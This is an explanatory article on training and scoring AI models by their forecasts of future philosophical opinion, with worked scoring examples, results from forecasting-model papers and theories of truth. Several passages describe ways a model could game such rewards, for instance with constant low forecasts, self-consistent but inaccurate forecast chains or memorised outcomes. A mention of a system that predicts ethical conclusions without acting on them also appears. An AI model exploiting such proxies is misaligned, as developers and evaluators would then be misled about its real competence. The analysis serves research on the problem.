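# Forecasting future philosophical consensus as a training target for AI

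## Why score an AI on what philosophers will later believe?

Forecasting future philosophical consensus is a proposed way to train and test AI on questions that have no agreed answers. A model is scored on how well it predicts what professional philosophers will later think about matters such as free will or the moral standing of animals. The idea belongs to a small area of AI safety research concerned with whether AI systems will be good at philosophy. Its methods come from weather forecasting and from forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known.

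### Reward and the missing answer key

The models discussed here are language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Developers usually build one in two stages. In the first, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word of existing text well. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a task and collects many attempts, and a grader (a person or another program) gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the process repeats with another task.

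Training responds only to the score, so its results depend heavily on the grader. A model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a program can check it line by line. Nobody can grade a forecast of "70 percent chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow" today, but by tomorrow night a rain gauge will have recorded whether it rained. Compatibilism is the claim that people can have free will even if earlier events fix every choice they make. No program can check that claim, and waiting a day or a year will not produce an instrument reading that bears on it.

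A developer could pay philosophers to grade the answers, but then the reward tracks what those philosophers find convincing now. Researchers call this a proxy target, something measurable that a model trains on in place of what its developer wants. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* attributes much of the difficulty of automating philosophy to the lack of clear working definitions and of any framework for judging whether a piece of philosophy succeeded.

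The philosopher Dan Kaufman, writing on the blog Leiter Reports (2026), goes further. He argues that credible disagreement has persisted for millennia on every significant subject in philosophy, including free will, and that nobody who has followed these disputes should expect the profession to eventually agree on a "pile of truths". But lasting disagreement would not show that philosophical questions have no answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they could never verify, such as that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe continue to exist. This may reassure a person deciding what to believe, but it doesn't help with training an AI, which still requires a numerical score.

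### The proposal in its plainest form

Philosophers' future opinion can serve as a training target. For example, a model could forecast whether at least 70 percent of professional philosophers will accept compatibilism in surveys in both 2045 and 2050. The model outputs a probability, say 0.2. In 2050 somebody checks the two surveys and records a 1 if both show that majority and a 0 otherwise. This step is the question's resolution, and the time between the forecast and the scoring date is its horizon. The surveys measure expert opinion, meaning the distribution of views among professional philosophers on a stated question. Consensus is a large, stable majority for one answer, here at least 70 percent in both surveys.

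The model is scored on how well it predicts what philosophers will later believe about, for example, compatibilism, not on whether compatibilism is true. The hope is that expert opinion drifts over decades toward the better-supported view, and that a model can't predict the drift without some understanding of the arguments that cause it. But opinion might follow fashion, or a model might predict it well from hiring patterns without understanding the arguments.

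Scoring a forecast requires a formula that compares the stated probability with the outcome, and a badly chosen one can reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks the chance of an event is 0.7, and says so, loses 0.3 if it happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the same forecaster claims certainty and says 1.0, the expected loss falls to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

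A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For the forecaster who believes 0.7, the choices now look like this:

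| Reported forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, whatever it is. If they believe p and report f, their expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. They can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p.

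In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Max Ghenis (2026) gives 0.25 as the score for random guessing, which is what anyone gets by answering 50 percent to every question. He cites a score of about 0.12 for the median of several forecasts on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

In the compatibilism example, a forecast of 0.2 earns 0.04 if no consensus forms and 0.64 if one does. If Kaufman is right and the big disputes are never settled, a model that outputs 0.02 for every question of this form will score a near-perfect 0.0004 each time, and its developer will learn nothing about how well it understands free will. A low score is informative only when compared with the score a forecaster would get on the same questions without considering the philosophy.

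### Training, examining and choosing a method

A developer could use such scores in quite different ways, and people can easily slide from one to another without noticing.

Training relies on forecasts of philosophical consensus more heavily than other uses do. The reward for each forecast is its negative Brier score, so training reinforces any habit that improves the forecasts. It will reward a sense of academic fashion as much as good judgement if both predict equally well. Training also requires many questions with known answers, and no developer can wait until 2050 to learn the outcomes.

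Scoring a finished model's forecasts is a milder intervention than training on them, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A hospital ethics board choosing which of two models to consult might compare how well each answered questions about how bioethicists' opinion changed over the past few years. The scores could still mislead the board, but neither model would have been trained to improve them.

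The remaining use is to choose a method of reasoning. Researchers could run one model under several sets of instructions, with one giving heavy weight to intuitions about particular cases and another preferring simple general principles, even when they have odd implications in some cases. They would then use whichever instructions produced the best forecasts to answer the philosophical question itself. This is close to a plan of Carl Shulman's, described by Bentham's Bulldog, to choose among AI systems by their record on checkable matters in general. Of all the uses, this one requires the largest inference from "good at predicting philosophers" to "good at philosophy", because the winning method has to work on a task nobody tested it on.

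### Why anyone wants this

Much of the worry comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety. He argues that AI systems get good at things where developers have enormous amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback. Philosophy has neither, and people poorly understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, which is the subject of metaphilosophy. Dai therefore expects that AI could speed up mathematics, coding, science and the manipulation of people far more than the thinking that should guide what people do with the results. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, discussed with Dai in an interview whether this lag is inevitable.

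*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* lays out the opposing view, that philosophy is not special in this way. Williamson, a former Oxford professor of logic, holds that philosophy is one more science, that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from each other, and that it advances by the small contributions of many people. If so, an AI that can automate physics and mathematics should be able to automate philosophy too. The post still concludes that Dai is more likely right. In a reply to the post, a reader asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its workings so much less well than those of mathematics or physics, and why AI has progressed so much faster in those fields. This seems to be the hardest question for Williamson's side.

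Bentham's Bulldog offers a different reason for optimism. Evolution never selected people for solving philosophical puzzles, yet the general intelligence it produced lets them make some progress on those puzzles, and perhaps general intelligence in machines will do the same. The essay leaves this open, since careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent while its starting points stay wrong. As of November 2025, 44 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 11 percent chance of a yes to will_aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area.) The group is small and "solved" is a high bar, so the forecast is evidence of pessimism among people who follow the topic, but of little else.

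Dai's diagnosis explains the appeal of forecasting, which would provide some of the feedback that philosophy lacks. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued that people reason badly over long chains of abstract argument unless they keep checking their conclusions against reality, and that good philosophy therefore needs regular contact with the world. Forecasting expert opinion does provide contact with the world, but only with the behaviour of philosophers, which is only indirectly connected to questions such as whether we have free will.

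*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which Joe Carlsmith of the AI company Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, starts from how people use ordinary concepts. People learn words like "honest" and "manipulative" from familiar cases, and philosophy is partly the craft of extending them to unfamiliar ones, which advanced AI systems will meet constantly. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence that has to decide whether an elaborate interaction, involving a million bots and a data structure no human could follow, counts as manipulating people. It can't simply ask humans, because they might not understand the case and the wording of the question might determine their answer. So the system has to extend the concept on its own, and Carlsmith thinks systematic failure here could be catastrophic.

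Dai made an earlier version of the point in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). People can notice that a moral question is strange, such as whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern, and feel confused by it, whereas the machine learning systems of the time would extrapolate more or less at random.

Carlsmith notes that it takes no subtle philosophy to condemn killing people or lying about one's motives, and that many philosophical mistakes do no lasting harm. He also divides the problem into capability (whether a system can reason in ways humans would endorse on reflection) and disposition (whether it actually will). He expects general progress to produce the capability eventually, and he worries more about disposition. If he is right, training an AI to forecast philosophers' opinions would mainly address the easier part. A system could accurately predict what philosophers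 will conclude about manipulation without acting on that conclusion.

His essay also raises the most direct published doubt about using later consensus as an answer key. He notes that in futurism or political argument, the evidence is hard to get in time, but researchers can grade short-range or old forecasts and learn something about the method. That kind of evidence is never available in philosophy and ethics. Researchers can observe how ethical thinking changes and where people come to agree, but whether those people are right is a separate question, and points of consensus "feel much less like 'ground truth'", the machine learning term for the outcomes used to check predictions.

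Later philosophical opinion is a proxy target, and measuring it more exactly would not remove this serious problem with the proposal. The problem is a little smaller if Carlsmith is right. He suspects that in parts of philosophy, especially ethics, there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, and that people want AI to extend it in *their* way. Where that holds, human opinion is closer to the right target than it would be in physics. But he also grants that different people might refine their concepts in different directions, and professional philosophers are only one group. What they say in 2050 may also differ from what they would endorse after thinking it through.

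### Has anyone proposed it?

Published work covers this proposal only in pieces. Nobody appears to have written up a plan to train a model specifically on philosophers' future opinions. Dai mentions an acquaintance who was pretty sure of an idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to publish it, and the idea remains unknown.

The closest relative is Ghenis's work on the values of the general public. He starts from the complaint that current methods align AI to what people prefer today, although moral views change, sometimes within a generation. Ghenis therefore wants to treat alignment partly as forecasting and to ask where human values are heading, which he presents as swapping an intractable philosophical question for an empirical one. His chapter *Simulating Values* sets out the plan in four steps:

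1. Train language models on decades of opinion surveys.
2. Test whether a model that has seen the data up to some year can predict the years after it.
3. If it can, project forward, perhaps a century, to what people would value after long reflection and in conditions of plenty.
4. Use that projection as the target for aligning AI.

Ghenis's target is the whole forecast distribution of values, so that an AI would act cautiously where large groups still disagree. He doesn't assume that everyone will converge. A version for philosophers could likewise forecast how they will be split among positions, instead of only the position most will hold.

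Ghenis has carried out the second step in a limited way. He reports that models beat a simple baseline on American survey data but missed a reversal in attitudes to same-sex relations. Similarly, *Beyond Static Snapshots (2026)* trains models on successive waves of the World Values Survey to predict the next wave for China and the United States.

The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. Testing a model on the years after a cutoff can show that it predicts what people later tell interviewers under ordinary conditions. But no survey has sampled a population after a century of reflection and material plenty, so success on that test gives little reason to trust the model's predictions about such a population. A plan aimed at philosophers could avoid some of this problem by keeping to dated questions about actual surveys, but it would have far less training data. The General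 Social Survey, Ghenis's main source, has interviewed more than 75,000 Americans over 35 rounds since 1972, and no survey of philosophers is close to that size.

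## How would the training signal work, step by step?

### One question, from wording to update

Researchers have already developed methods for training models to forecast news events. The following example shows how these methods would apply to forecasting philosophers' opinions. The example and its survey figures are invented.

The developer starts with a question on which philosophers' views might change, such as "Do insects have moral standing?" A later survey will have to use the same wording and offer the same answers, here yes, no and other. The developer also fixes the population to survey, for example all permanent staff at a set list of 100 philosophy departments, so that a change in who receives the survey is not mistaken for a change of mind. Suppose a 2026 survey of this group finds 30 percent answering yes, 50 percent no and 20 percent other.

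The model receives the question and the 2026 result and predicts how the answers will divide in 2036. The developer collects four attempts. Ten years later a repeat survey finds 40 percent yes, 43 percent no and 17 percent other. For each attempt, a program squares the gap between the predicted and the actual share of each answer and adds up the squares, which extends the Brier score to questions with several answers. An attempt that predicted 42, 40 and 18 percent gets this penalty:

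(0.42 − 0.40)² + (0.40 − 0.43)² + (0.18 − 0.17)² = 0.0014

The reward is the penalty with a minus sign in front.

| Attempt | Yes | No | Other | Penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.0158 | +0.0175 |
| B | 42% | 40% | 18% | 0.0014 | +0.0319 |
| C | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.0398 | −0.0065 |
| D | 20% | 62% | 18% | 0.0762 | −0.0429 |

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all four attempts. This comparison is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most recent work on training forecasters uses. In this example, GRPO makes the text of A and B more probable, including the reasoning before their forecasts, and the text of C and D less probable.

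Attempt A is the no-change baseline, the forecast that opinion will stay where it was last measured. Subtracting its penalty from every attempt's would leave the advantages unchanged, so the baseline has no effect on training, but it matters when the developer judges the finished model.

A single predicted share doesn't show how uncertain the model is. If a model considers a yes share of 20 or 60 percent in 2036 equally likely, its best prediction under a squared penalty is 40 percent, the same number a model certain of 40 percent would report. To distinguish the two, a developer can instead ask for the probability that the yes share will be at least 30 percent, at least 50 percent, and at least 70 percent. The uncertain model should answer 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the certain one 1, 0 and 0. The ordinary Brier score applies to each answer.

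### The wait

Training runs take weeks, and the survey in the example arrives after ten years. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that does wait for real outcomes, but only for one day. Each evening at 20:00 the system takes 500 yes-or-no questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. The model searches the web and outputs a probability, and the system stores the whole attempt. At 20:30 the next evening the system looks up what happened, fills in the rewards and updates the model.

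Even at this speed, outcomes often come late. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65 percent of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Han and colleagues discard those questions and leave longer delays to future work.

A developer could easily store the insect forecasts until 2036, but by then the model that wrote them would be long out of use. The update would change the probability of text that the model's successor might never produce. Learning also needs many rounds, each starting from the model improved in the previous round. Han and colleagues ran eight daily rounds. With a ten-year horizon, eight rounds would take 80 years.

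Most developers avoid the wait by using events that have already happened. A language model's training text is meant to contain nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. The developer can therefore ask the model to forecast an election held after that date, even though the developer already knows who won. This works well for forecasts a few weeks ahead. For a ten-year shift in philosophy, it requires a model whose training text stops ten years ago, and information from after the cutoff may still get into that text (leakage).

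### Scoring a forecast against the next forecast

Another way to shorten the wait is to score each forecast against a later one. In 2026, the model forecasts the results of the 2036 survey. It forecasts them again in 2027, after a year of new articles and perhaps a new survey, and the developer scores the first forecast against the second. Temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, similarly adjusts each prediction toward the one that follows it.

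The mathematics behind this is simple. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, set it out with a small model of a rocket launch, and it applies equally well to the insects. Take the question whether at least half of the philosophers will say yes in 2036. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that strong new evidence of insect pain appears in 2027. If it does, the chance of a yes majority is 0.6, and if it doesn't, 0.1. Today's best forecast is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

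0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

A well-informed forecast made at the end of 2027 will be either 0.6 or 0.1, and its average will also be 0.25. So a model trained on many of these later forecasts should arrive at the same answer as one trained on many final outcomes. The later forecast also varies less than the outcome, which can only be 0 or 1. Its variance is 0.0525, against 0.1875 for the outcome. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found conditions under which a forecast from partway through is a better training label than the outcome itself.

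All of this assumes that the later forecast is a good one. If the chain never includes an actual outcome, training will reward the model for consistent forecasts, whether or not they are accurate. The penalty for each link is the squared difference between one year's forecast and the next, so a model that outputs 0.9 every year has a total penalty of zero, as does one that outputs 0.05 every year. If the penalty also changes the later forecast, training even discourages the model from responding to new evidence, because any change in its forecast adds to the penalty.

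A real outcome at the end fixes this, though slowly. For example, a model might start by forecasting 0.9 at every stage for many similar questions, 30 percent of which turn out yes. Each round of training moves every forecast to the average of its target across these questions. The target is the next forecast or, for the last forecast, the outcome.

| | Three years before | Two years before | One year before |
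|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After round 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| After round 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After round 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The correction travels back one link per round. Without the outcome, the top row would repeat forever.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's own later forecast could serve as a label even for questions that nobody can settle cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. Philosophical questions look like natural candidates. But the later forecast has to draw on information that the earlier one lacked, and the model that makes it must already be accurate, which a developer can only check by comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

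Yearly surveys would provide actual results for training one-year forecasts. Two-year forecasts could then train against the one-year forecasts made a year later, and so on up to ten years. In principle, one year of observed change across many questions could train forecasts for 2036. This only works if opinion in the other nine years changes the way it did in the observed year, which seems doubtful for the shifts people care most about. For example, if an unexpected book changes the debate in 2031, the 2027 data would not help the model predict that change.

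We have a little evidence on how outcome training affects forecasts several years out. *OpenForecaster*, a companion post to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (discussed below), gives results for forecasts covering 2025 to 2028. Training on short-range outcomes reduced logical inconsistencies in those forecasts by 15 percent on one overall measure and 4 percent on another. But inconsistencies about negation, where the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, rose by 46 and 37 percent. These are tests of consistency, and the model in the toy example that always answers 0.9 would pass many of them.

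### Training on real events

Over the last two years, several groups have trained language models on real outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the method. The researchers freeze a collection of news articles at some date, and a language model writes yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. The model in training sees only articles published by that date and makes four forecasts per question. A separate model, which never sees the forecasts, reads later news and records what happened, and the researchers drop any question it can't settle with high confidence. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is another proper scoring rule.

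Researchers trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with horizons of days to several weeks. On 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247, about what always answering 50 percent would get, to 0.179. A version about seven times larger that did not get this training scored 0.211. The trained model was also much better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70 percent likely happened closer to 70 percent of the time.

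Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, object to yes-or-no questions because a model with faulty reasoning still has an even chance of being right, and training then reinforces that reasoning. They generated about 52,000 questions with short free-form answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, from roughly 248,000 news articles. Their reward combines accuracy with a version of the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone damaged calibration, while using the Brier version alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. They report that their small trained model, with 8 billion parameters, is competitive with much larger commercial models.

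The British start-up Mantic reported a similar experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026. Training on about 10,000 questions raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50 percent to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it marginally ahead of the best general models of the time. Mantic also reports that answering 18.8 percent to every question, the rate of yes outcomes in the previous tournament, would score 22.3, which is almost half the trained model's score and requires no reading of the questions. A model that forecasts philosophers' opinions needs a similar comparison with a forecast of no change, which could be much harder to beat because opinion often moves little.

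Most of these projects gather the background reading in advance. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model search for evidence during training, on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. The model's calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On a variant of the Brier score, the trained model finished just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 to 0.256, but that difference is too small to mean much on 265 questions.

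### Models and human forecasters

AI models now forecast events about as well as very good human forecasters. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test that the Forecasting Research Institute maintains, superforecasters scored 0.096 in the summer of 2024 and the best model scored 0.122, where lower is better, according to Lee and colleagues. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

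The institute points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical method linking them to the present becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company whose business depends on superforecasters, is more critical. It says that the people in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, though team discussion is part of what makes them good forecasters. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prediction-market prices it could see, so the model may have added almost nothing of its own on those questions.

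Metaculus avoids the old-baseline problem by running new contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. The professionals won clearly in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question in the summer 2026 round, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. According to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times), an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal tournament, for the first time in September 2026, and AI systems also took second and fifth places. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among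 the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

As of late 2026, these contests make it hard to deny that language models can forecast events a few days to a few months away. The 2015 study that Hindustan Times cites as evidence of superforecasters' skill covered events up to 300 days ahead. Neither the contests nor the study measures how well people or models forecast opinion over decades.

### What philosophy lacks

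Event forecasting has a large supply of questions. Han and colleagues' system generates about 2,000 a day, and Metaculus scored 297 in its spring 2026 tournament, all of which resolved between January and May. By contrast, if a survey put 50 questions to philosophers every ten years, collecting the 5,120 examples that Turtel and colleagues used would take about a thousand years. Even then, there would be fewer independent examples than that, because answers within a survey move together. If departments hire more people who work on animal minds, for example, opinion may shift at once on insects, fish and the ethics of eating meat, and those three questions would provide closer to one independent example than three.

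Lee and colleagues call this sparsity and give the example of American presidential elections, which happen every four years. For rare events, they recommend training on the market's forecast as well as the outcome, because a crowd's probability carries more information than a single yes or no. Philosophy mostly lacks such forecasts. Even the Metaculus question on AI's philosophical competence drew only 44 forecasters, and questions about narrower disputes would probably draw fewer.

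Outcomes are also harder to establish. A program can usually find out from the news who became prime minister, but it can't work out the distribution of views among philosophers from journal articles, because the people who publish on a question are rarely typical of the profession. Without a survey, the developer would be scoring the model against published views.

The best way around the shortage may be to train the model on plentiful news events and then ask it to forecast philosophers' views. Some skill does carry over between subjects. Turtel and colleagues' model improved on human-written Metaculus questions after training only on machine-written ones, and Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting training also improved calibration on general knowledge and science tests. A well-calibrated model would at least avoid overconfident forecasts of the 2036 survey. But knowing how often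 dramatic things happen in politics is a different skill from seeing which argument about insects will persuade people, and no published test shows that training the first improves the second.

### Learning to forecast and remembering what happened

A model trained on past outcomes may get better at weighing evidence, or it may simply memorize how events turned out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of training on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" The first answer reveals much of the second. Putting the questions in date order helps, but it doesn't reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead.

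Philosophical opinion is especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose that between 2010 and 2020 philosophers became more sympathetic to animals on most questions about them (again an invented case). A developer trains a model on half of those questions and tests it on the other half. The model can score well by learning only that sympathy for animals rose in the 2010s, which a forecaster in 2010 wouldn't have known. Turtel and colleagues guard against this by training only on forecasts from January 2025 or earlier and testing only on forecasts from February 2025 or later.

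Lee and colleagues argue that when a model has already memorized the outcome, training rewards recall and improves neither search nor reasoning. One warning sign is that forecasts drift toward 0 or 100 percent after repeated passes over the same questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper from some of the same researchers as *Future-as-Label*, describes extreme overconfidence and even gibberish output under standard GRPO-style updates. Its remedies include changes to the update formula and a rule for stopping training early. Afifi and colleagues train on each question only once.

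Lee and colleagues also propose training on past events that models recall poorly. Survey results on obscure philosophical questions might qualify. To check, a developer could ask the model what share of philosophers held a given view in a later survey, and drop every question it answers correctly. This test would miss some cases, because a model that can't give the exact percentage may still have learned the direction of the change from the thousands of later articles that took the new view for granted.

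## Should the target be actual future opinion or the agreement ideal inquiry would reach?

The invented 2036 survey on insects would give the developer a number, but philosophers could still be wrong in 2036. A rich donor might have paid for fifty new posts in one school of thought, or they might not yet have found the best argument. That is a reason to aim instead at end-of-inquiry agreement, the view inquirers would share if investigation went on as long and as well as possible, though nobody can ever survey it. Ghenis's plan to project public values forward to a time of long reflection has a target of this kind.

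A model that perfectly predicts the 2036 survey could still mislead its developer in two ways. Philosophers in 2036 may not believe what they would believe after ideal inquiry, and ideal inquiry may end in a mistake. Some philosophers deny that ideal inquiry could be mistaken, because they think truth is whatever it would agree on. If they are right, the developer only has to worry that the survey differs from what ideal inquiry would conclude.

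### Peirce's fated opinion

The best-known account of agreement through ideal inquiry comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he describes scientists measuring the speed of light in different ways, such as from the movements of Venus or the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their results differ at first but converge as each scientist improves his method. Peirce thought all scientific research works like this, and that by "truth" we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

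Peirce idealises how far inquiry goes, and he doesn't require the inquirers to be human. He allows that everyone might perversely accept some arbitrary claim for as long as the human species lasts, but says that a later species able to investigate would still eventually reach the true opinion. So on his view, every survey of philosophers until human extinction could show unanimous agreement on something false.

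It is less clear that Peirce meant agreement to *make* an opinion true. In *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (2000), the philosopher Crispin Wright doubts that Peirce ever clearly held the view now called "Peircean", that a claim is true if and only if people would believe it under ideal conditions. Peirce seems to have thought that agreement would actually come. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, he later wrote less about fate and unanimity, and by 1901 he described truth as the "ideal limit" of endless investigation. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes the philosopher Robert Lane's reading, on which Peirce also believed in a world that is the way it is whatever anyone thinks. In that case inquirers would agree because the world leads them all to the same opinion.

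Peirce's confidence also rested on experiment. In the same essay he complains that philosophers have cared less about the facts than about which belief best fits their system, and that they don't seem to expect their disputes to end. Surveys can test whether philosophers converge in practice, but his example of the speed of light is a poor guide to what they will do, because they can't measure free will as physicists measure light.

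### Wright's durable justification

Wright's version doesn't mention agreement. In *Truth* (1998), he calls a claim superassertible if someone investigating it could, in the world as it is, become justified in accepting it, and that justification would survive any amount of further relevant information. Suppose a philosopher finds a good argument that insects have moral standing, and nothing anyone could later learn would undermine it. The claim is then superassertible, even if most philosophers never read the argument.

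Wright lists basic principles that any notion of truth has to satisfy, for example that a claim can be true without being justified, and that whatever is true at one time is true at all times. He argues that superassertibility satisfies these principles in some areas of thought, and that in those areas we may take truth to consist in it. Where a claim could be true even if no evidence for it were available, truth has to be something else. *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability* (2008) presses an objection from James Van Cleve and Terrence Horgan that the superassertibility theory has a formal defect similar to that of cruder attempts to define truth by evidence.

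Superassertibility would make an awkward forecasting question because the question could only resolve negatively. A developer can find out that later work has defeated an argument, but can never establish that no later work would defeat it.

### Ideal reasoners and extrapolated wishes

Michael Smith applied a similar idea to ethics in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Roughly, he argues that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the relevant true beliefs, had no false ones, and deliberated well. Smith thinks talk of moral reasons presupposes that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If they wouldn't, there would be no moral facts of the kind we think we are discussing. Unlike Peirce, who idealises the investigation, Smith idealises the person, and he uses convergence to explain what is right,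 not what is true in general.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes what he would want a superintelligent AI to do. His example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and proposes that the AI work out the volition of all humankind and act on the parts that cohere. The extrapolation covers what people would want if they

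- knew more;
- thought faster, which includes thinking better;
- were more like the people they wish they were, so that Fred's hatred of Steve wouldn't count as a wish to have Steve killed;
- had grown up further together, since a person deciding alone in a padded cell might end up somewhere strange.

People would also have a say in which of their desires count and in how the AI interprets the result. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, because coherence isn't decided by majority vote.

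Yudkowsky is specifying a goal, not defining truth. The diamond is in box B whatever anyone would think after reflection, and the AI has to know that before it can work out what Fred wants. Such a goal may be what a developer needs for philosophical questions about what to value, as Carlsmith also suspects, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether insects feel pain.

Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can go badly. Spread means the result is unpredictable, for example because it depends on choices people haven't made yet. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would want a banana only if they didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He calls these quantities ad hoc, but two of them can be measured, at least crudely, in philosophers.

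### When ideal conditions change the answer

The best-known technical objection to defining any fact by what would happen under other conditions is that those conditions can change the fact. Suppose the claim "Philosophers pay too little attention to insects" is true today. Under ideal conditions philosophers would study insects properly, so they would correctly deny the claim. If a claim is true only when ideal inquirers would believe it, this one is false today, which contradicts what we supposed.

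In *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, Shope (1978) named this mistake the conditional fallacy and found it in many philosophers' work, including John Rawls's definition of "good".

Alvin Plantinga turned a version of it into an argument against defining truth by ideal belief. In Wright's simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that, necessarily, any claim is true if and only if people would believe it under ideal conditions.
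2. Apply this to the claim "Conditions are ideal".
3. If conditions were ideal and people didn't believe that they were, the claim would be true and people wouldn't believe it under ideal conditions. Step 1 rules this out.
4. So under ideal conditions people would believe that conditions are ideal.
5. By step 1, the claim is therefore true, and conditions are ideal already.

Defenders of such a definition don't want this result. According to Brogaard and Salerno's *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, Plantinga concluded that the only sensible way to hold such a view is to believe in God.

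Wright thinks the mistake is avoidable. He replaces the definition with the weaker principle that if people examined a claim under good enough conditions, then *in those conditions* it would be true if and only if they believed it. This makes ideal inquirers right about the world they live in, but it doesn't directly imply anything about ours, so step 5 no longer follows.

If the target is the agreement ideal inquiry would reach, a correct forecast applies to our own situation only if idealising the conditions doesn't change the answer. That condition seems to hold for compatibilism, since better funding for philosophy departments wouldn't change whether people have free will. It is much less likely to hold for questions about what present-day people should do with limited time and knowledge. A developer can usually avoid this problem by dating the question, for example by asking later inquirers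 whether philosophers in 2026 paid too little attention to insects, but those inquirers would then need evidence about 2026.

### Evidence that no longer exists

In the 1980s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended the idea that truth can't be completely independent of the possibility of justification. By the 1990s he accepted that there are truths nobody can verify, and he used the case of Lizzie Borden to explain why. A jury acquitted Borden of the 1892 axe murders of her father and stepmother, and it is quite possible that nobody will ever know whether she committed them. Putnam argued that if she did, that alone makes it true that she did, and that there is nothing mysterious about a killer nobody can identify.

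Peirce answered an earlier form of the objection, which concerned lost books and forgotten events. He asked who would have thought, a few years before, that we could learn what distant stars are made of, and who could say what a million years of science would fail to discover. This is a fair reply about stars, because their light still reaches us, but it doesn't work for a fact that has left no trace.

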